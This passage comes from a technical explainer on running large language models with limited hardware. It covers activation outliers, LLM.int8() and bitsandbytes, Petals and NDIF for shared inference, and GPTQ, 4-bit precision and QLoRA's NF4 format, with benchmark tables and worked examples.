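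In his blog post, Dettmers offered an explanation of the outliers that he called speculative. A layer can multiply a very large value by a negative weight to push another feature far below zero, and the next nonlinear function turns that feature into zero or nearly zero. If the large value is always in the same dimension, every layer can use it to remove features irrelevant to the text. Zeroing the outliers shows that the model needs them, but not that they are used to remove features.

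### Whether size causes the outliers

The jump near 6.7B is weaker evidence about the effect of size than it first appears, because the 6B and 6.7B models on either side of it came from different developers and training software. Meta's next smaller model has 2.7B parameters, and fewer of its layers had outliers than in the 1.3B model. Dettmers and colleagues found that outliers were more closely linked to perplexity than to size, and models that predicted C4 better tended to have more outlier dimensions. They concluded that size was only one of several factors.

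A direct test requires training the same model several times with different settings. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 6B model at the AI company Cohere. Each version took about 72 hours to train on 128 cores of Google's TPU v4 chips. The researchers applied vector-wise 8-bit quantization without decomposition to each version and measured the average loss across eight tasks on A100 GPUs.

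Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, reduced the loss from 1.36% at a setting of 0.001 to 0.09% at 0.1. Limiting the size of the gradients removed the 1.36% loss. The 16-bit format also affected the loss. A model trained in float16 with a weight decay of 0.01 lost 1.73%, while the same model trained in bfloat16, which covers a much wider range of values with less precision, lost nothing.

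Cohere then used the best settings to train a 52B model. Its average score was 77.31 in 16 bits and 77.39 with both weights and hidden states in 8 bits, though the paper also mentions a loss of 0.26%. OPT-66B had lost about 42% on three of the tasks with simple 8-bit quantization. None of Cohere's 6B models or its fully trained models had an outlier dimension by the LLM.int8() definition.

This is good evidence that a large model need not have these outliers, but the evidence about which setting causes them is weaker. Every 6B version lost less than 2%, far below the loss for OPT-66B, and Ahmadian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of outlier dimensions and the loss from quantization. They also did not train a 52B model with the worse settings.

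Small models can have the same problem. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, trained 125M-parameter models at ETH Zürich. With the usual design and the Adam optimizer, quantizing weights and hidden states to 8 bits raised perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4. With a different optimizer and without the standard normalization layers, which rescale hidden states to a similar size, perplexity rose only from 14.71 to 14.87. Their methods also reduced outliers in models of up to 7B parameters. Plain absmax quantization also badly damaged Meta's 125M model, which had a perplexity of 87.76 afterward.

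Research in 2026 has mostly concerned "massive activations", a related phenomenon in which a few dimensions take extreme values at only a handful of tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), a New York University study, traced them to one or two early layers in Llama and Qwen models of 7B to 14B parameters. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the extreme values remain until a late layer cancels them. The researchers could suppress them by changing the normalization, without making the model worse at predicting text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to the normalization and feed-forward weights of one layer.

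Outliers may also arise because attention weights must add up to 100%, even when an attention head has nothing useful to contribute. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier research that linked outliers to heads that learn to leave the hidden state almost unchanged, and that reduced the outliers by modifying attention.

Chen, Tian and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Baidu compared recent models in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026). The largest activation they list for Qwen3.5-27B was 167, while for Gemma 3 27B, which has the same number of parameters, it was 696,320. Within some families, the peak still rose with size, as in Qwen2.5, where it went from 7,968 at 1.5B to 22,144 at 32B. The study only measured existing models, so it cannot separate the causes, but its results rule out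 a single model size at which large activations appear.

The dispute has little practical effect on users of LLM.int8(), because the software detects outliers in whatever model it runs. The dispute matters more for simpler 8-bit methods, which may work well on one model and fail on another of the same size.

### What it saved and what it cost

LLM.int8() reduced the memory for BLOOM-176B by a factor of 1.96, from 352 GB to about 180 GB. The factor is slightly below two because some parts, such as the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors, stay at 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues listed the largest model that each of several common set-ups could run:

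| Hardware | Total GPU memory | At 16 bits | With LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight RTX 3090s | 192 GB | OPT-66B | OPT-175B or BLOOM |
| Four RTX 3090s | 96 GB | OPT-30B | OPT-66B |
| Google Colab, paid | 15 GB | GPT-J 6B | OPT-13B |
| Google Colab, free | 12 GB | GPT-2 1.3B | T5-11B |

Eight second-hand RTX 3090s would have cost about $10,400 at the September 2024 prices given earlier, while the five 80 GB A100s that BLOOM needs at 16 bits would have cost $95,000. The eight cards have only about 12 GB left after loading BLOOM, which limits how much text they can process at once. Fitting a 65B model on a 48 GB card still required 4-bit storage, which QLoRA later used.

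LLM.int8()'s effect on speed depended on model size. Finding the outliers, rounding the rest and combining the two results all take time, and small matrices do not keep the GPU busy enough to make up for it. In tests of one matrix multiplication from models shaped like GPT-3, LLM.int8() ran at 0.14 times the 16-bit speed for the smallest model and 0.86 times for the 6.7B model. It was faster than 16-bit at 13B (1.22 times) and 175B (1.81 times).

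Whole models ran slower with LLM.int8(). Dettmers and colleagues measured 239 milliseconds per token for BLOOM at 16 bits on eight 80 GB A100s, and 247 with LLM.int8() on three. Hugging Face reported a slowdown of 15 to 23% for BLOOM. The 11B version of T5 took 11.7 milliseconds per token on two 15 GB T4 cards without LLM.int8() and 43.5 on one card with it, though programmers soon reduced the slower time to about 25. A researcher with only one T4 could not fit the model on the card without LLM.int8().

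The method is for inference. It does not shrink the gradients or Adam's running averages. Dettmers and colleagues left 8-bit training at scale as an open problem after quality dropped in some early tests.

### bitsandbytes

Dettmers released the code in bitsandbytes, his open-source library for quantization. The library also contains 8-bit optimizers from an earlier paper by Dettmers and three co-authors. These store Adam's two averages in 8 bits and use a separate scaling constant for each small block of numbers, so that an outlier affects only its own block. Storing each average in one byte instead of four would reduce the memory needed for full fine-tuning from 12 bytes per parameter to about 6.

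Hugging Face became involved after BigScience finished training BLOOM. The two organizations wanted the model to run on fewer GPUs, and they heard about the 8-bit research through the BigScience community. On 17 August 2022 Hugging Face announced that its Transformers library, which many researchers already used to load models, could use LLM.int8(). As PyTorch's *Finetune LLMs on your own consumer hardware* shows, users only have to add one setting, `load_in_8bit=True`, to the command that loads the model. The software then quantizes the weights as it moves them to the GPU.

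This let people who knew nothing about quantization use the method. They did not have to retrain the model, supply sample data or write code for the GPU. T5-11B, which takes up 42 GB in its original 32-bit form, needed 11 GB and ran in a free Colab notebook. Petals also used 8-bit weights, so that BLOOM could be split across fewer machines.

The first version needed a fairly recent Nvidia card and could not run on an ordinary processor. Users also could not publish an 8-bit model and load it directly, so each user had to download the full-size file and quantize it on their own machine. Hugging Face's library now offers 4-bit loading in the same way, through `load_in_4bit=True`.

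## Petals and NDIF: sharing one large model over a network, from 2022

Even with 8-bit weights, BLOOM-176B needs eight RTX 3090s or three 80 GB A100s. Few research groups had that many GPUs free, but several groups together often did. Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues released in 2022, connects GPUs over the internet so that each holds part of a single model. Its developers worked at HSE University, the Russian technology company Yandex, Hugging Face and the University of Washington.

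A team at Northeastern University in Boston later built NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which keeps whole models on a supercomputer. Researchers send it small programs that read or change a model's hidden states while the model runs.

### How Petals produces one token

In Petals, a person who wants to use the model runs a client, a person who lends a GPU runs a server, and the same person can do both. BLOOM has 70 layers, and each server holds as many consecutive layers as fit in its GPU memory. The client holds only the embedding table, which has 3.6 billion parameters, or about 2% of the model. The table is kept in RAM, so the client needs at least 12 GB of RAM but no GPU.

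To add one token to a text:

1. The client looks up the latest token in the embedding table and gets a vector of 14,336 numbers.
2. It sends the vector to the first server, which runs its layers and sends the result to the next server, with a copy to the client.
3. The other servers in the chain do the same until the vector has been through all 70 layers.
4. The client multiplies the final vector by the embedding table to get a score for each of 250,880 possible tokens. It picks one and starts again with that token.

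Petals sends very little data over the network. It rounds the hidden states to 8 bits before sending them, so each token's vector takes about 14 KB, which a 100 Mbit/s connection can transmit in about a millisecond. Offloading has to copy all 176 GB of BLOOM's 8-bit weights to the GPU for each token.

Most of the network delay comes from latency, the time even a very short message takes to arrive. Every server in the chain adds some, so a shorter chain is faster. At 16 bits, BLOOM takes up 352 GB and needs at least 44 servers with 8 GB of GPU memory each, while 22 are enough with 8-bit weights.

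When Borzunov and colleagues raised the simulated round-trip latency from under 5 milliseconds to 100, a chain of three servers slowed from 0.60 to 0.81 seconds per token, and a chain of 12 slowed from 0.81 to 1.75. The higher latency added 70 to 80 milliseconds per server, so going from 44 servers to 22 would save more than 1.5 seconds per token at that latency. Using 8-bit weights slowed the computation by 5 to 6% on eight A100s. The developers called this slowdown negligible for large batches, but their figures show about the same percentage at every batch size.

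### Choosing a route and covering every layer

Several servers may hold the same layer, so the client has to choose a chain. It estimates the time for each possible chain:

time per token = sum over servers of (network latency + layers run × time per layer)

Each server measures and publishes its computing speed, and the client measures latency by sending the servers short test messages. Suppose one chain has two servers with a latency of 100 milliseconds each, and each server runs 35 layers at 5 milliseconds per layer. A pass through the chain takes 2 × (100 + 175) = 550 milliseconds. Another chain has ten servers with a latency of 60 milliseconds each, and each server runs 7 layers at 3 milliseconds per layer. Its GPUs are faster and its servers are closer, but a pass takes 10 × (60 + 21) = 810 milliseconds.

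The client searches in the background for the fastest chain. It uses an algorithm called D* Lite, which can update a route without repeating the whole search when a server appears or disappears.

The servers also have to decide which layers to hold. A group of servers running one model, called a swarm, can process text only as fast as the layer with the least capacity allows. Each server lists its layers and speed in a distributed hash table, a directory stored across the participants' machines instead of on a central server. A new server uses this directory to find the layers with the least capacity.

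For example, suppose a model has six layers, and the servers holding each layer can process a combined 200, 150, 80, 90, 80 and 200 tokens per second, respectively. A new server has room for two consecutive layers. It picks the pair whose slower layer has the lowest speed, and breaks ties by comparing the faster layers. Layers 3 and 4 tie with layers 4 and 5, at 80 and 90 tokens per second, so the server takes the earlier pair. Layer 5 still runs at 80, so the swarm gets faster only when another server joins and takes that layer.

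Because servers also leave, each one regularly checks whether it would be more useful running different layers. It simulates how the other servers would respond if it switched, and it switches only if the swarm's total speed would rise by at least 20%. Switching more often would be wasteful, because a server that loads new layers loses its stored data for any text in progress.

In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) simulated 206 servers that joined and left in daily cycles, with between 15 and 110 active at a time. The swarm's speed was usually within 10 to 15% of the best possible. When servers chose layers at random instead, the swarm could not run the model for most of the test because some layers had no server. The simulation used made-up speeds and no GPUs, so it tests the assignment method but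 not the complete system.

### Recovering when a server disconnects

The attention part of a layer uses two vectors for every earlier token, called its key and its value. These do not change as the text grows, so a server stores them instead of recomputing them for each new token. In a model the size of GPT-3, storing them for a text of 2,048 tokens takes 9.6 GB of memory.

If a server disconnects, its stored keys and values are lost. The client therefore keeps a second cache of every vector that went into each server's layers. It finds a replacement server and sends it the lost server's vectors, which the replacement runs through its layers to rebuild the keys and values. The other servers keep their stored keys and values.

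Borzunov and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods on a 7.1B version of BLOOM. They ran the model at 32 bits, split across four GeForce 1080 Ti cards in one machine, and made transfers between the cards fail at random. The table shows tokens per second for texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Method | No failures | 0.01% fail | 0.1% fail | 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store keys and values, restart the text after a failure | 15.5 | 11.8 | 0.48 | Unfinished after an hour |
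| Store nothing, recompute all earlier tokens each time | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Petals | 10.7 | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

A text of this length needs about 4,000 transfers between the four cards, so a failure rate of 0.1% means about four failures per text. At that rate, restarting after each failure is very slow, while Petals keeps most of its speed. When nothing failed, Petals was about 30% slower than ordinary caching, which the developers attributed to less mature code.

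### Fine-tuning without changing the servers

Petals also supports parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The weights on the servers stay frozen, and the client stores everything that training changes. In prompt tuning, for example, the client puts a few trainable vectors in front of the text and sends the whole sequence through the chain. It measures the error in the output and sends the gradient back through the same servers in reverse order. Each server computes how the error depends on the vectors it received and passes that gradient on. The client then updates the trainable vectors with an ordinary optimizer.

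Several people can therefore train different things on the same servers at once without affecting each other. Recovering from a failure is also simpler than in text generation. Servers do not need to store keys and values between training requests, so the client can repeat the failed request.

The developers timed this on BLOOM-176B with three A100 servers and a client that used no GPU. The task was classification, with batches of 32 texts of 128 tokens each. With 16 trainable vectors, the model processed 273 tokens per second in the forward pass and 83 in the backward pass. One training step therefore took about 65 seconds, and 1,000 steps would take about 18 hours.

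Training the model to predict text was 5 to 10 times slower for a client without a GPU, because the client had to compute 250,880 scores at every position. The published timings cover only trainable vectors, placed either at the start of the input or in every layer. Borzunov and colleagues wrote that the same interface can support LoRA but did not report its speed.

### Measured speeds, and offloading as the alternative

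The main tests used BLOOM-176B with 8-bit weights. The developers measured how fast the model generated one text, token by token, and how fast it processed a batch of 64 existing texts of 128 tokens each.

| Set-up | Writing one text, tokens per second | Reading 64 texts, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Three A100s in one machine, without Petals | 2.46 | 279.5 |
| Petals, three A100 servers, fast local network | 1.71 | 253.6 |
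| Petals, ten RTX 3090 servers, fast local network | 1.65 | 230.1 |
| Petals, 14 servers in Europe and North America | 0.83 | 179.4 |
| Offloading on one A100, calculated limit | 0.18 | 170.3 |
| Offloading on one A100, measured | 0.0495 | 152.4 |
| Offloading on one RTX 3090, measured | 0.0427 | 109.3 |

The test with 14 servers was the most realistic. The servers belonged to private individuals and university labs, had one card each, such as an RTX 2080 Ti or an A5000, and used internet connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s. Four were behind firewalls. Together they took 1.2 seconds to write each token, so a 200-token answer took about four minutes. Offloading on one A100 would have taken more than 18 minutes for the same answer at its calculated maximum speed, and 67 minutes at the speed the developers measured with DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for running and training large models.

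For reading, offloading was nearly as fast as the 14 servers, because each time a layer was copied to the GPU, it processed 8,192 tokens instead of one. Petals, meanwhile, had to send much more data between servers, since the hidden states for 8,192 tokens take up about 117 MB even at 8 bits. On 12 simulated servers, slowing the connection from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s made no difference to writing speed but reduced reading speed from 180 tokens per second to 66.

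The calculated limit of 170 tokens per second for reading is hard to interpret. Copying all the weights takes 5.5 seconds, so a GPU that computed instantly could read almost 1,500 tokens per second. The calculated limit must include other delays that the developers do not explain. The measured speed of 152 tokens per second is a safer figure, though better offloading software might improve on it.

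Sharing can even make reading slower than offloading. In one test, ten RTX 3090 servers each had a client using the swarm at the same time. On a fast local network, each client could write 1.17 tokens per second and read 131, both faster than offloading on its own card. With 100 Mbit/s connections and a latency of 100 milliseconds, each could write 0.34 tokens per second, eight times the speed of offloading, but could read only 17, compared with 109 for offloading. The developers concluded that a group of researchers would get much better inference speed by pooling their hardware than by offloading separately, which is right for writing but depends on the network for reading.

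Probing mostly requires processing existing text rather than generating it. Three thousand statements of 30 tokens each come to 90,000 tokens, which would take about ten minutes at the measured offloading speed on one A100 and a little over eight minutes at the speed of the 14 servers. A researcher with an A100 and enough ordinary memory would therefore gain little from using Petals for this work.

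Memory is an obstacle, though, because offloading BLOOM at 8 bits takes about 180 GB of ordinary memory on every machine. A Petals server needs only 16 GB, and a client needs 12 GB. Petals was also far better for conversation and for any experiment in which each prompt depends on the model's last answer, but offloading can generate short answers in bulk at a reasonable speed when the prompts are ready in advance.

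In December 2023, Borzunov and colleagues added results for Llama 2 70B, Meta's successor to LLaMA, stored at 4 bits on three 16 GB T4 cards. On a fast network, Petals generated 2.29 tokens per second, about 16 times the 0.139 from offloading on one T4. Petals processed input text at 155 tokens per second, compared with 140 for offloading, but a slower connection with 100 milliseconds of latency reduced its speed to 129, below offloading. At 4 bits, the weights of a 70B model take 35 GB and fit on a single 48 GB card, so by then only people with smaller cards needed to share a model of this size.

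### Trusting strangers' servers

The servers that hold the first layers can work out a client's text from the vectors they receive, so Borzunov and colleagues advised people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private swarm. For example, several labs with access to the same confidential dataset could run one together.

A server could also return wrong values, through a fault or on purpose. The client and the next server can compare checksums to make sure they received the same vector, but a server that computes the wrong result and sends it to both would pass this check. The developers suggested several remedies:

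- Trusted participants could send test requests that look like normal ones and ban servers that answer incorrectly.
- Servers could put down a deposit and lose it if someone proved their output wrong.
- Clients could run the same data through two separate chains and compare the results.

The first two were ideas for future versions. A client can already use the third, but it doubles the work. Wrong values matter more in a probing study than in a chat, because a person reading a chat may notice nonsense, while a few thousand corrupted vectors could lower a probe's accuracy without anyone noticing.

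Petals also depends on volunteers contributing GPUs, but clients do not have to run a server in return. The developers proposed reward points that contributors could spend on faster service. The Petals code last changed in September 2024, according to an index of open-source projects. A lab can still run the software on its own machines, even if there are too few volunteers to host a whole model.

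### How NDIF runs an experiment

NDIF came from interpretability research, which studies what models compute internally. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) compared the largest open-weight model in each of 184 papers from this field with the models that developers were releasing. In 2019 and 2020 the median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

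They suggested that engineering and hardware were part of the reason. Some researchers choose small models because they are easier to understand, so the survey cannot show how much engineering and hardware mattered. All the papers also came from the reference list of a single review.

Researchers write experiments for NDIF with NNsight, a library that extends PyTorch, the software most of them already use to run models. In one example, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three values in one of its middle layers to 10. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment runs as follows:

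1. NNsight loads an outline of the model on the researcher's computer, with the shape of every layer but none of the weights.
2. The researcher writes the change as ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block. NNsight does not run the code yet. It records the operations as a graph, including where they read values from the model and where they write values back.
3. When the block ends, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where it joins a queue for that model.
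4. NDIF runs the prompt through its loaded copy of the model. At each layer the graph refers to, it carries out the researcher's operations and continues with the changed values.
5. NDIF sends back only the results that the researcher marked for saving.

The researcher can test the same code on a small local model first. To send it to NDIF, they only need to add the setting `remote=True`.

Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB of memory at 16 bits, so NDIF splits each of its layers across many GPUs. When an experiment reads a hidden state, NDIF collects the pieces from all the GPUs, runs the researcher's operations on the complete vector and splits it up again. The researcher does not have to write any code for the collecting or splitting.

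A value from a late layer cannot change an earlier layer in the same pass, because the earlier layer has already run, but researchers can put several passes into one request and use values from one pass in a later one. They can also compute gradients and train small sets of weights this way. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published sample code that trains a rank-4 LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 70B and a linear probe on the 405B model, both on NDIF's hardware.

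The graph also makes it safer for many people to share one copy of a model, since each experiment changes only its own pass, without altering the stored weights. Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for similar experiments, lets researchers run any code, so each needs a separate copy of the model. NNsight has changed since the 2024 paper, and in June 2025 NDIF (2025) announced a test version that could run any code inside the marked block, without the placeholder objects that earlier versions used to record operations.

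### How fast NDIF is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching through NDIF and directly on a machine with four H100s. Activation patching copies hidden states from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see which ones change the answer. Each run used 32 examples, and the times are in seconds.

| Model | Loading, own machine | Loading, NDIF | One run, own machine | One run, NDIF |
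|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| OPT-66B | 23.7 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF has a short loading time because the models are already in GPU memory, but each run takes longer because the request and the results have to cross the network. From these figures, someone who loads a model once and keeps running experiments would take less time overall on their own machine after about 28 runs with OPT-66B or 114 with Llama 3.1 70B. But most university groups can't afford a machine with four H100s, so for them NDIF's speed matters less than being able to use such a model at all.

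Waiting times depend on how many other people are using the same model. The team tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on one 48 GB card and up to 100 simulated users, who each sent a prompt of up to 24 tokens and asked for the output of one layer. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because NDIF handled the requests one after another. The team planned to process several users' requests together in future. Real experiments are often much larger, so queues could be longer than in the test.

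### Who pays for NDIF and who can use it

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the project, and NDIF says its computing power comes from the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The part it uses includes H200 and A40 GPUs, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* also mentions the related DeltaAI cluster and resources from NAIRR, a national programme that gives American researchers access to computing for AI. The charity Open Philanthropy supported several of the paper's authors.

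NDIF is free to use, and its NSF-funded hardware is for research and teaching by people with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can download NNsight and the NDIF server software and run them on their own machines. The developers were still updating the server code in January 2026, according to the index entry for NDIF's *National Deep Inference Fabric* (2023).

NDIF offers a limited choice of models. Early users tested Llama 3.1 405B in a 2024 pilot. In autumn 2025, NDIF (2025) sought testers for a feature that loads other models on request, and it aimed to eventually offer any model on Hugging Face. In April 2026, NDIF offered several sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also showed OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J 6B and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell.

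A June 2026 copy of NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, marked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 as "warm". Presumably the hot models were already in GPU memory and the warm ones had to be loaded first. If so, the advantage in loading time does not fully apply to the two largest models, which are the hardest to run elsewhere.

Researchers cannot use NDIF to study closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, whose owners do not release the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued that companies could offer the same kind of access without releasing them. For some open-weight models, users need the developer's permission to run them on NDIF.

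### Volunteers or a central host

The main technical difference is where the researcher's own code runs. With Petals, it runs on the researcher's computer, so to change a hidden state halfway through the model, the client has to receive it from one server, edit it and send it to the next. With NDIF, the code runs on the supercomputer that hosts the model, so the hidden states don't need to leave that machine.

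Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured the effect by installing both systems on a server with one A6000 card and connecting to it at about 60 MB per second. The two were about equally fast when the researcher only wanted the model's final hidden states. NDIF was much faster for activation patching because it could compute the result on the server and return a few numbers, while Petals had to send whole hidden states in both directions. The NDIF team ran this comparison itself and used only one server, which is not how people normally run Petals. The result is still what one would expect from the two designs, and the gap should grow with the amount of text.

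NDIF also gives more detailed access than Petals, because NNsight can read and change values inside any layer. Petals returns the hidden states between layers, which is enough for most probes. To change something inside a layer, such as one part of its attention, a researcher would have to run that layer on their own machine and use the swarm for the rest.

Petals gives its users more independence than NDIF does. Any group that together has enough graphics cards can start a swarm, wherever its members are, and keep it running as long as they like. NDIF's users depend on one team's funding, choice of models and rules about who may apply. They also have to let that team's machines process their prompts and code, but they know who runs those machines, whereas users of a public swarm don't.

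## QLoRA, 2023: fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on one GPU

A 65B model needs 4-bit weights to fit on a 48 GB card. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, compared with 256 for an 8-bit number, so rounding causes much larger errors. Two studies from late 2022 found that 4-bit models could still work well for inference. QLoRA then made it possible to fine-tune them.

### How GPTQ corrects rounding errors

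The simplest way to quantize a weight matrix is to round each weight to the nearest storage value without considering the others. LLM.int8() does this, and it works well at 8 bits. *GPTQ* (2022), by Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues at IST Austria, ETH Zürich and the company Neural Magic, instead rounds the weights in sequence. After rounding each one, it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error.

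GPTQ goes through the model layer by layer. For each weight matrix W, the aim is to find a quantized matrix Ŵ that changes the layer's output as little as possible on some sample inputs X:

minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖²

Only the output counts, so an error in one weight does little harm if an error in another cancels it. When the software rounds weight wᵢ, it changes every weight wⱼ in the same row that it has not yet rounded:

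change in wⱼ = −(wᵢ − round(wᵢ)) × [H⁻¹]ⱼᵢ ÷ [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

The matrix H = 2XXᵀ measures how the inputs vary together, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose a row has two weights of 0.4, the storage values are whole numbers, and the sample inputs are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The correct outputs are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Rounding both weights to 0 makes every output 0, and the squared errors add up to 0.96. With GPTQ, the first weight also becomes 0, but the formula then raises the second from 0.4 to 0.6, which rounds to 1. The outputs are 1, 0 and 1, and the squared errors add up to 0.56. The layer's output is closer to the original than with plain rounding, even though the second weight has moved further from its original value.

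An earlier method by some of the same researchers used this formula, but it worked out the best order for rounding the weights separately for each row. That method took about an hour on a model with 25 million parameters. Frantar and colleagues found that rounding the weights in a fixed order works nearly as well in large layers. All rows can then use the same order, so the software updates H⁻¹ only once per column instead of once per weight. They also had to calculate the inverse in a more stable way, because small numerical errors built up and ruined some layers in models of more than a few billion parameters.

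GPTQ used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4 as sample inputs. It ran on one 80 GB A100 and kept only a small part of the model in GPU memory at a time. Quantizing OPT-13B took 21 minutes, and quantizing OPT-175B took 4.2 hours. The table shows the perplexity of the OPT models on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Method | 1.3B | 6.7B | 13B | 30B | 66B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
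| 16 bits | 14.63 | 10.86 | 10.13 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.34 |
| 4 bits, nearest value | 48.17 | 12.10 | 11.32 | 10.98 | 110 | 10.54 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 15.47 | 11.39 | 10.31 | 9.63 | 9.55 | 8.37 |
| 3 bits, nearest value | 13,000 | 5,800 | 3,400 | 1,600 | 6,100 | 7,300 |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 20.97 | 14.86 | 11.61 | 10.27 | 14.16 | 8.68 |

With simple rounding to 4 bits, the 175B model predicted text worse than the 13B model did at 16 bits. GPTQ raised its perplexity by only 0.03. Quantization generally hurt larger models less than smaller ones. The 66B model was an exception, perhaps because many units in its early layers are inactive. BLOOM-176B was easier to quantize, and simple rounding to 4 bits raised its perplexity only from 8.11 to 8.37.

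At 3 bits, OPT-175B takes up about 63 GB, plus 9 GB for the stored keys and values of a 2,048-token text, so it fits on one 80 GB A100, while LLM.int8() needs three. The 3-bit model was also faster, taking 130 milliseconds per token on two A6000s, compared with 589 for the 16-bit version on eight. When generating one token at a time, a GPU spends most of its time reading weights from memory, and smaller weights take less time to read.

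Frantar and colleagues tested only perplexity and a few simple tasks, and they thought the effect of compression on biased output deserved a thorough study.

### More parameters at fewer bits

A 30B model at 8 bits and a 60B model at 4 bits both take up 30 GB. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) tested which performs better. They ran more than 35,000 tests at the University of Washington on models from 19 million to 176 billion parameters, including OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-2. They stored the weights at 3 to 8 bits, or at 16 bits for comparison, and kept the hidden states at 16 bits. They mainly measured average accuracy on four tasks of the kind used to test LLM.int8().

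For a fixed amount of memory, accuracy rose as precision dropped from 16 bits to 4 and the freed space was used for more parameters. At 3 bits accuracy fell, and the largest OPT and Pythia models did little better than random guessing. The one exception was BLOOM-176B, which did slightly better at 3 bits than at 4, but the difference was not significant.

Storing a model in 4 bits still loses some accuracy, but doubling the number of parameters usually improves a model more than halving the precision harms it. A researcher who wants to study one particular model may still prefer 8 bits if the GPU has enough memory.

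The result also depends on how the software quantizes the weights. OPT-13B at 4 bits takes up about as much memory as OPT-6.7B at 8 bits. In the GPTQ table, the 13B model with simple 4-bit rounding has a perplexity of 11.32, which is worse than the 10.86 of the 6.7B model at full precision. With GPTQ, the 13B model has a perplexity of 10.31, clearly better than the 6.7B model.

QLoRA uses two methods that Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found to improve 4-bit models without sample inputs. The first gives each small block of weights its own scaling constant. Shrinking the blocks from 1,024 weights to 64 adds only 0.24 bits per weight, but it raised Pythia's accuracy almost as much as a whole extra bit would have. The second spaces the 16 values that 4 bits can represent to match how the weights are distributed.

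### Storing the weights in NF4

Dettmers and colleagues presented QLoRA at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. QLoRA freezes a model's 4-bit weights and trains a 16-bit LoRA adapter alongside them. Training the 4-bit weights directly would not work, because training consists of many tiny changes, and rounding to one of only 16 possible values would erase nearly all of them.

To store the frozen weights, QLoRA splits each matrix into blocks of 64. It divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, so the results lie between −1 and 1. It then replaces each result with the nearest of 16 fixed values.

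The weights of a trained model roughly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with most of them close to zero, so evenly spaced values would be a poor choice. Dettmers and colleagues designed NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat) so that normally distributed weights would be assigned to each of the 16 values about equally often. The design uses the quantile function Q, where Q(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, Q(0.5) is 0 and Q(0.9) is 1.28.

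A symmetrical set of 16 values would not include zero, which the format has to represent exactly. The designers therefore constructed the positive and negative halves separately. These formulas reproduce the values they published:

positive values = Q(0.5 + 0.4677 × i ÷ 8) ÷ 1.848, for i = 1 to 8

negative values = −Q(0.5 + 0.4677 × i ÷ 7) ÷ 1.848, for i = 1 to 7

Equal steps in probability become unequal steps between the values. The number 1.848 is Q(0.9677), so dividing by it makes the outermost values exactly −1 and 1. With zero added, the full set is:

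−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1

QLoRA's 4-bit format represents each scaled weight as one of 16 values between -1 and 1. Neighboring values are 0.08 to 0.09 apart around zero and about 0.3 apart at the ends, while even spacing would put them all 0.133 apart. To scale a weight, the software divides it by the largest absolute weight in its block. If that largest weight is 0.08, a weight of 0.03 becomes 0.375, and the nearest of the 16 values is 0.338. The software stores the 4-bit code for 0.338 and later multiplies 0.338 by 0.08 to get 0.027.

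Dettmers and colleagues used a statistical test to check whether the weights of each hidden unit in the 7B LLaMA model were normally distributed. 7.5% of the units failed, when about 5% would fail by chance if all the weights were normally distributed.

"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" describes NF4 as information-theoretically optimal, because each code carries the most information when all 16 are equally common. With blocks of 64 weights, the codes are only approximately equally common. The largest of 64 normally distributed weights is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, while NF4 places its outermost values at 1.85, so the codes near zero come up more often than those at the ends.

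A direct comparison of formats is better evidence. On models from 125M to 13B parameters, average perplexity was 34.34 with 4-bit whole numbers, 31.07 and 29.48 with two kinds of 4-bit floating-point number, and 27.41 with NF4.

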